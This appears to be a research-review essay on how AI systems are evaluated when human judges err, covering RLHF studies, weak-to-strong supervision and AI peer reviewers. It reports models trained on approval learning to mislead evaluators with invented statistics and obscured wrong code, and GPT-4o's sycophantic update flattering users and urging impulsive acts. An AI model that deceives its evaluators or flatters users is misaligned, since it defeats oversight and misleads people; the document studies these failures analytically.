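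*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses an idea similar to one from the prize contest. It trains a language model on judgements from several levels of oversight, each labelled by level, and then asks for the judgement of an "ideal" evaluator. The centre objected in the contest that a model trained this way may learn only how each existing level judges, and behave badly when asked about a level with no training data. Researchers could test this on questions with known answers by checking whether the model's "ideal" judgements are right where even the best evaluator in the training data was wrong.

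### Training on human approval

The usual way to train on human judgements is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the original model to earn higher predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes a model better at the task or only better at winning approval.

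Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model read a story, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a model wrote short programs and earned an automatic reward for passing the two simplest of a problem's tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

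For 250 questions in each task, human evaluators then judged outputs produced before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements.

| | Stories, reward built for the task | Stories, general reward | Programs |
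|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

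These figures also give a rough estimate of which errors increased. Evaluators err by approving wrong outputs or rejecting right ones. Their error rate is the sum of these two rates, and the approval rate minus the correctness rate is the difference between them. If correctness stayed constant, wrong approvals rose by about 14 points for programs and wrong rejections hardly changed, as would happen if mistakes became more convincing. But in the first column, wrong approvals rose by about 11 points and wrong rejections by about 5, so nearly a third of the extra errors came from evaluators rejecting correct answers, which more persuasive arguments can't easily explain.

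Wen and colleagues found that the trained story model invented more convincing evidence, such as plausible statistics, and contradicted itself less. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote.

The evaluators' three-minute limit matters to the result because the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), too many to read carefully in that time. The "correct" answers came from other people who had no time limit. For the story questions, the experiment therefore compares hurried human judgement with careful human judgement. This is realistic for much commercial feedback, but it doesn't measure how well attentive experts would do.

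### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. The program cut each story to a small fraction of its length before passing it to the model. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it against the text.

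In this setup, the model had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward model, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. But the trained model also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The reward also rose, so approval and correctness improved together.

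Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design, because the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids and that the paper never mentioned the restriction.

The replication is good evidence that the original story result doesn't represent ordinary RLHF, but weaker evidence about what caused that result. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing information. But when they removed the full stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy hardly improved and the pattern still didn't return, so the newer model or the added reasoning must have contributed.

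They also didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. They retrained only the story model with the general reward. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which is a smaller fault but may still have inflated the effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward AI systems for misleading people, and that this has happened with commercial systems trained on user feedback. One such system was GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that the company released on 24–25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

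The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and raters in other settings show the same tendency. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and others of preference data from Anthropic, in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

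OpenAI's checks before the release did not include a test for flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

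In this case, approval misled developers about a widely used product. The case doesn't show how large the gap was, because OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model was right before and after the update. Several changes also happened at once, so it is uncertain how much user ratings were to blame. Users and the company also judged the model over different periods. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

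### Strong students of weak supervisors

Approval training changes what a system aims for. A separate question is what happens when the system is simply more capable than whoever provides the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by replacing the human supervisor with a small language model and the stronger system with a large one. Both came from the GPT-4 family, so these are results for models of 2023. The experiment had three steps:

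1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new items. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. They trained the large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have achieved.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves despite the faulty labels:

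$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that reaches its own ceiling scores 1. Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the gain depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their supervisor's performance and their own ceiling. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. On predicting which ChatGPT response people had preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

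The last task is the closest to RLHF, so its low score is a reason for caution about relying on weak supervision there. But the "correct answers" in that task were human preferences, so the result measures how well a student recovers what people like from a weak model's labels, not how well it recovers the truth from people's labels.

A student can be much better than its supervisor and still copy nearly half of its mistakes, which PGR doesn't measure. Burns and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the student agreed with its supervisor. Suppose a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 two-option items, the ceiling is 90, and a student is right on 75 and agrees with its supervisor on 71. The student's PGR is 0.5. Because two wrong answers to a two-option item must match, these figures imply that the student repeats 18 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes, corrects 22 and makes 7 new ones.

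In many of the experiments, students agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have shared some of its mistakes. Longer training could make this worse. On the language questions, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but identifying the peak required the correct answers. Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained this way on unlimited data would become a perfect copy of its supervisor.

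Larger students, however, copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. This counts against the idea that a more capable system must imitate its supervisor more closely. Burns and colleagues strengthened the effect by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few settings, the student then agreed with the correct answers more often than with its training labels. The method worked better on some tasks than others.

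*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical account of these results, supported by experiments. It finds that the supervisor's quality limits the student, and that too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's errors. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student trained to predict a quantity beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. In such cases, an evaluator who rewarded agreement with the supervisor would penalise the disagreement that makes the student better.

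Human supervisors may be harder for a model to outperform than the smaller models that supervised the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Burns and colleagues point out that these students might have had no ready-made representation of how a smaller model errs, whereas future systems will probably have a good one of how people err. Centaur's success at predicting people's choices makes this concern more plausible. The students had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about such tasks, so the relevant knowledge may have been unusually easy to elicit. Consistent human biases are also easier to learn than scattered mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' early tests, students improved more when the supervisor's mistakes were hard to imitate, and a chess model can similarly outplay the people it copies when their mistakes are scattered.

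### Better evaluators and checkable answers

The gap also depends on the judges, whom developers could help by providing models that criticise answers, generate test cases or argue the opposing side in a debate. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tried such aids on subtle, misleading errors. In their programming study, evaluators could write tests and run the code, and they spent slightly more time and effort on the trained model's programs, but their error rate still rose by 14 percentage points. This is some evidence that a basic tool isn't enough, but we can't infer much from it about the stronger aids.

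Where a correct answer exists, developers can reward it directly. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward caused most of the harm, rather than reinforcement learning in general. In a 2026 post on automating alignment research, Anthropic similarly favours starting with problems that have public benchmarks, which it contrasts with hard-to-supervise problems such as eliciting latent knowledge.

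An incomplete automatic check doesn't avoid the problem. Wen's programming model trained on two easy tests per problem, out of an average of 34, rather than on human ratings. It still learned to write programs that looked correct to people who relied on easy tests.

### What a shrinking gap would look like

The share of wrong answers that people approve, $f$, can move in the opposite direction from the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved, which is $(1 - c)f$ for a system with accuracy $c$. For example, a more capable system could make fewer mistakes but more convincing ones.

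Combining the two studies of the story task gives a rough example. In the corrected experiment, wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%. If people's approval of wrong answers had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did with the general reward in Wen and colleagues' study, approved mistakes would still have fallen from about 24 to 20 in every 100 answers. They would have increased only if people had come to approve more than 85% of wrong answers. With the rise to 70.2%, though, a person given a wrong answer would have been more likely to accept it. Nobody measured human approval in the corrected experiment, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why an evaluator should report both the error rate and the share of wrong answers that people approve.

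PGR needs similar care because it can rise even as a student falls further short of its ceiling. If a student's ceiling is 10 points above its supervisor and it recovers 25% of the gap, it falls 7.5 points short. A larger student with a ceiling 20 points above the same supervisor could recover 50% and fall 10 points short. On chess puzzles, PGR declined as students grew larger under the same supervisor, so the loss from weak labels there grew with capability.

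To show that the gap is shrinking, researchers would need to test increasingly capable systems on items with known answers that they had kept out of training. The same kind of evaluators, with the same time and tools, would judge every system. Approved mistakes would have to become rarer without $f$ rising, and the systems would have to become more accurate on the items that evaluators get wrong. For the two reporters, the decisive test would use cases built to deceive people. A reporter trained only on human answers to easy cases would have to keep reporting the tampering as the deceptions became harder for people to detect.

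## Where no answer key exists: AI reviewers of scientific papers

Checking a system on the items people get wrong requires known answers. Peer review offers few, because experts disagree and a paper's influence emerges slowly. Even so, the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of its 22,977 main-track submissions an AI-written review.

The obvious substitute for an answer key is the committee's decision to accept or reject a paper. Every submission gets one, and because it combines the views of several experts, some of their individual errors should cancel out. On this view, an AI reviewer that can't predict the decision is probably missing something that experts see.

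### Predicting the decision

In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) treated the official decisions on 1,963 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR as the right answers. They had a language model review each paper in several roles, such as a theorist and an empiricist, and then combine the reviews into one verdict. The combined verdict matched the decision on 81.8% of papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The best single role reached 71.9%.

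The sampled papers were probably easier to judge than the conference's submissions as a whole. The sample included every paper chosen for a talk or a "spotlight", and these made up 66% of the accepted papers in the sample but 16% of those at the conference. Such papers should be easier to tell from rejected ones than borderline acceptances are.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used official reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detection program had labelled as fully AI-generated. For 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review, they tested how well the average human score and the average AI score each predicted the decision. The AUC (the chance that an accepted paper outscores a rejected one) was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores.

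A smaller test shows how much models differ. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026), three models reviewed the same versions of 50 ICLR submissions that human reviewers had seen. Human scores were 1.53 points higher on average for accepted papers than for rejected ones. The gap was 0.87 for GPT-5 and close to zero for Llama and Qwen, which gave nearly every paper about 8. Scores that vary so little can't separate good papers from bad ones, whether or not the acceptance decisions were right.

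### When reviewers help to make the decision

Human reviewers have an advantage in most of these comparisons because their scores influence the decision they are supposed to predict. Suppose three reviewers each toss a coin and the committee follows the majority. Each reviewer will match the decision 75% of the time, while an outsider who judges every paper perfectly will match it only 50% of the time.

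Competent reviewers get a similar bonus. In the earlier example, three raters who were each right 80% of the time matched the majority ten points more often than an equally skilled outsider did. An outsider with unrelated errors who was right on 90% of items would match the majority on 81.8%. These figures don't carry over to ICLR, because real committees don't simply count votes. Sahu and colleagues describe one paper that the committee rejected even though every human reviewer favoured it. Still, a two-point human lead in matching decisions is no evidence that the human reviewers judged papers better.

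The comparison by Baumann and colleagues is fairer, because the committee received both the human and the AI reviews. But papers had about four reviews each, most of them human, so the human average usually combined more scores and probably had more influence. Committee members may also have discounted reviews that looked machine-written. Either effect could widen the gap even if the human reviewers' judgement was no better.

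The comparison can also favor the AI. *An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI scores predicted human experts' final decisions on 114 conference submissions with an AUC of 0.78. If the experts read the AI reviews before deciding, some of that success comes from the reviews' influence on them.

In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) draw a broader conclusion from accept/reject decisions, inferring that the five AI systems they tested lack the "merit-sensitive judgment" of human experts. They scored human reviews and the systems' reviews of 600 papers from three conferences. On one measure, the share of a paper's known critical flaws that a review mentioned, human reviewers scored 4.9 percentage points higher for rejected papers than for accepted ones. Almost none of the AI systems' scores differed significantly between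 the two groups.

The evidence doesn't support that inference. Committees may have rejected papers because the human reviewers found critical flaws in them. A reviewer who found every flaw in every paper would score 100% on both accepted and rejected papers, so equal scores on the two groups can't count against an AI system on this measure.

The test was also less sensitive for the AI systems because their flaw scores varied up to twice as much as the human ones. With 404 accepted and 196 rejected papers, a gap of 4.9 points is roughly three and a half standard errors for the human reviews but about two for the AI reviews. Two standard errors is not significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests, so an AI system could have had the same gap as the humans without the test detecting it.

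### How far decisions repeat

In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. The committees disagreed on about 26% of all the duplicated papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021.

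These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees choosing that many at random would have agreed on 61–65% of papers. The real committees agreed on 74% and 77%, a kappa of about one third. They agreed more often than chance would predict, but their decisions were still a poor answer key for individual papers.

Suppose every paper has a right verdict, and two committees miss it equally often and independently. If they agree on 77% of papers, each is right on about 87%. A reviewer who always gave the right verdict would then match only about 87% of either committee's decisions and appear to be wrong on the rest.

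Duplicate committees could make the comparison between human and AI reviewers fairer. An evaluator could score the first committee's reviewers and an AI reviewer against the second committee's decision, which neither had influenced. This would remove the circularity but still reward any prejudice the two committees shared.

Acceptance prediction can therefore support a claim about what committees will do. This helps an author decide where to submit a paper, and a tool for that purpose should also predict the committee's mistakes. But accurate predictions can't establish that an AI reviewer recognises good science.

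### Judging the criticisms

Two reviewers can recommend rejecting the same paper, one for a valid reason and the other because of a misreading. A measure based on verdicts treats these reviews as equal, so some researchers judge the text of the reviews instead.

The result changed when Sahu and colleagues had an AI judge compare reviews in pairs for qualities such as depth and helpfulness. The combined AI reviewer had an Elo score of 1657 and the average human 540, a gap at which the AI review should win more than 99 comparisons in 100. They conclude that people judge papers well but write less helpful reviews. The AI judge may also have favoured reviews that looked thorough. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews.

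Kim and colleagues had scientists judge the criticisms. They collected the official reviews of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. They divided the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. Over 469 hours, 45 scientists from matching fields rated each one in three steps:

1. **Correctness:** is the main point right and clearly stated?
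2. **Significance:** if it is correct, does it concern something important, something marginal or something not worth mentioning?
3. **Evidence:** if it is correct and at least marginally significant, does the reviewer support it well enough?

A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, had the highest level of significance and came with enough evidence. The scientists also chose each paper's best and worst human reviewers.

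| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the top-rated humans, but their correct points were more often important. In the last column, GPT-5.2's lead was statistically significant, while the other two models were indistinguishable from the top-rated humans.

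Different instructions may explain part of that lead. Kim and colleagues told the models to raise no more than five issues and only significant ones, while human reviewers could write as much as they liked. This limit probably raises the AI's percentage of important points, because a human who adds small corrections lowers their percentage without making the review less useful. The researchers, however, consider the limit a stricter bar for the AI. The top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259, so the humans made about twice as many good criticisms. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the top-rated human in 48.6% of cases.

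### Criticisms that no human raised

About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews. An evaluation based on agreement would count all of these as errors. The scientists rated 81.8% of them correct and 48.1% fully positive, so about one AI criticism in eight was both new and fully positive.

Low agreement is also normal among human reviewers. On average, 25.8% of one person's criticisms reappeared in another person's review of the same paper, and a single AI reviewer covered a similar share, 27.1%. If the evaluator had used one human review as the answer key, a second competent human would have seemed to miss about three quarters of the problems.

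These overlap figures are uncertain. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify which criticisms were similar, after testing it on 164 hand-labelled pairs. It wrongly matched only 3.2% of the dissimilar pairs, but human reviewers make similar criticisms so rarely that about half of the matches it found between their reviews would have been false. The researchers corrected for such errors, but the 95% confidence interval for the 26% figure still runs from 16% to 35%.

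AI reviewers repeated one another much more than human reviewers did. Two criticisms from different AI reviewers of the same paper made the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues found repetition across papers too. In their simulated reviews, Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. Adding more AI reviewers therefore brings fewer new criticisms than adding the same number of people.

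Kim and colleagues then built a benchmark that again relies partly on agreement with human reviewers. Among other things, it measures how many of the good human criticisms an AI reviewer also raises. GPT-5.4 raised 26.6% of them when limited to five criticisms and 42.3% when allowed fifteen, so the score depends heavily on how many criticisms the model may make. The researchers describe the shortfall as a gap from the human ceiling, but no single human reviewer would raise all the criticisms their colleagues did.

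### Mistakes and conventions

The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses that Kim and colleagues consider characteristic of AI reviewers. The most common were ignorance of a field's norms, demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope, and claims that something was missing when the paper contained it.

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, objected that a paper on air pollution didn't correct a known bias in climate models. The scientist pointed to lines 489–496 of the manuscript, which describe the correction. Anyone can read those lines and confirm that the AI was wrong.

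In another case, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist agreed that the information was missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep such details internal. The AI correctly identified the missing information but misjudged the custom. Whether that makes it a worse reviewer depends on whether the custom is good, which the study can't determine by asking people who follow it.

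The ratings are human judgements, and scientists sometimes disagreed. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, though kappa was only 0.28 because most criticisms were correct. They agreed on significance, which has three levels, 59.9% of the time. Random disagreements like these largely cancel out over hundreds of criticisms, but this doesn't remove the effects of conventions that scientists share.

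Judging one criticism at a time still has clear advantages over matching verdicts. The question is narrower, and a specialist can often settle it by checking the manuscript. An AI reviewer can also get credit for a correct criticism that the official reviewers didn't raise.

Hiding the source of each criticism would help guard against bias for or against AI, as it did in the comparison of human and machine coders. The scientists in this study could tell which reviews were AI-generated because their questionnaire used labels such as "AI Reviewer 1". Knowing this could have made them more suspicious or more impressed. Baumann and colleagues describe an experiment set up by NeurIPS 2026 with better protection against such bias. It randomly assigns reviewers to work alone or with one of two kinds of AI help, and senior committee members assess the reviews without knowing which kind of help, if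 any, the reviewer had.

Specialists' ratings of each criticism an AI reviewer makes can support the claim that they find its criticisms correct and useful. The claim is strongest when the specialists can point to a line in the paper, and weakest when they have to judge how much a problem matters.

### Citations and replication

Some evidence about a paper's quality arrives after review. Citations are the easiest to count, but each one is another researcher's choice, and acceptance at a well-known conference may itself attract readers. Baumann and colleagues cite a follow-up of NeurIPS 2014 that found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the accepted papers. This is only weak evidence against the reviewers, because accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect.

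AI reviewers may do better by this measure. Kim and colleagues cite *From Replication to Redesign*, in which language models that compared papers in pairs identified high-impact papers more accurately than a rating-based method. Such a result can support the claim that a system predicts influence, but it doesn't show that the system can tell whether a paper's conclusions are true, since researchers also cite work that turns out to be wrong.

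Replication, in which other researchers repeat a study to see if they get the same result, is closer to a test of truth. It could support the claim that a reviewer recognises unreliable findings. But it takes time and money, so most papers would have no outcome to score, like the defendants whom judges jail before trial. None of the research teams discussed here checked whether the findings in their papers replicated.

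### Planting the errors

Evaluators who can't wait for an outcome can insert an error into a paper and check whether the reviewer finds it. Kim and colleagues describe FLAWS (2025), a benchmark of 713 pairs, each consisting of a peer-reviewed paper and an error inserted into it. Each error invalidates one of the paper's claims, and a language model has to identify and locate it.

The answer key then no longer depends on what reviewers noticed. Phan and colleagues, by contrast, compiled their list of known flaws from human and AI reviews, after an AI judge had removed invalid criticisms. The AI system Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws on that list, while human reviewers found 31%. However, the list omits any flaw that all the reviewers missed.

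A planted-error test must also count false alarms. A reviewer that objected to every paragraph would find every planted error, so evaluators should also run the same reviewer on the unaltered paper. Someone has to check its objections there too, because published papers contain mistakes of their own and an unexpected objection may be correct. Baumann and colleagues cite false-alarm rates as high as 35% for current tools that look for errors in papers.

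Baumann and colleagues also tried the reverse, changing a paper's wording without adding new research. They had a language model rewrite 60 ICLR submissions after reading an AI review of each, for about $0.25 per paper. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

The researchers found that the edits were mainly stylistic, such as more words like "robust" and "consistent", and that the more substantial additions were mostly interpretations that the experiments didn't support. Clearer writing can deserve a higher score, but this is still good evidence that authors can raise AI scores without improving the science. Only AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers, so we don't know whether human reviewers would have been harder to sway.

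Planting errors in papers can test whether an AI reviewer detects errors of that kind. It provides little evidence of whether the reviewer can recognise an important new idea, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those that authors make themselves.

Giving the same altered papers to human reviewers would also supply the items needed to check for shared mistakes, namely the planted errors that people miss. If the reviewers missed half, 100 papers with one error each would yield about 50 items.
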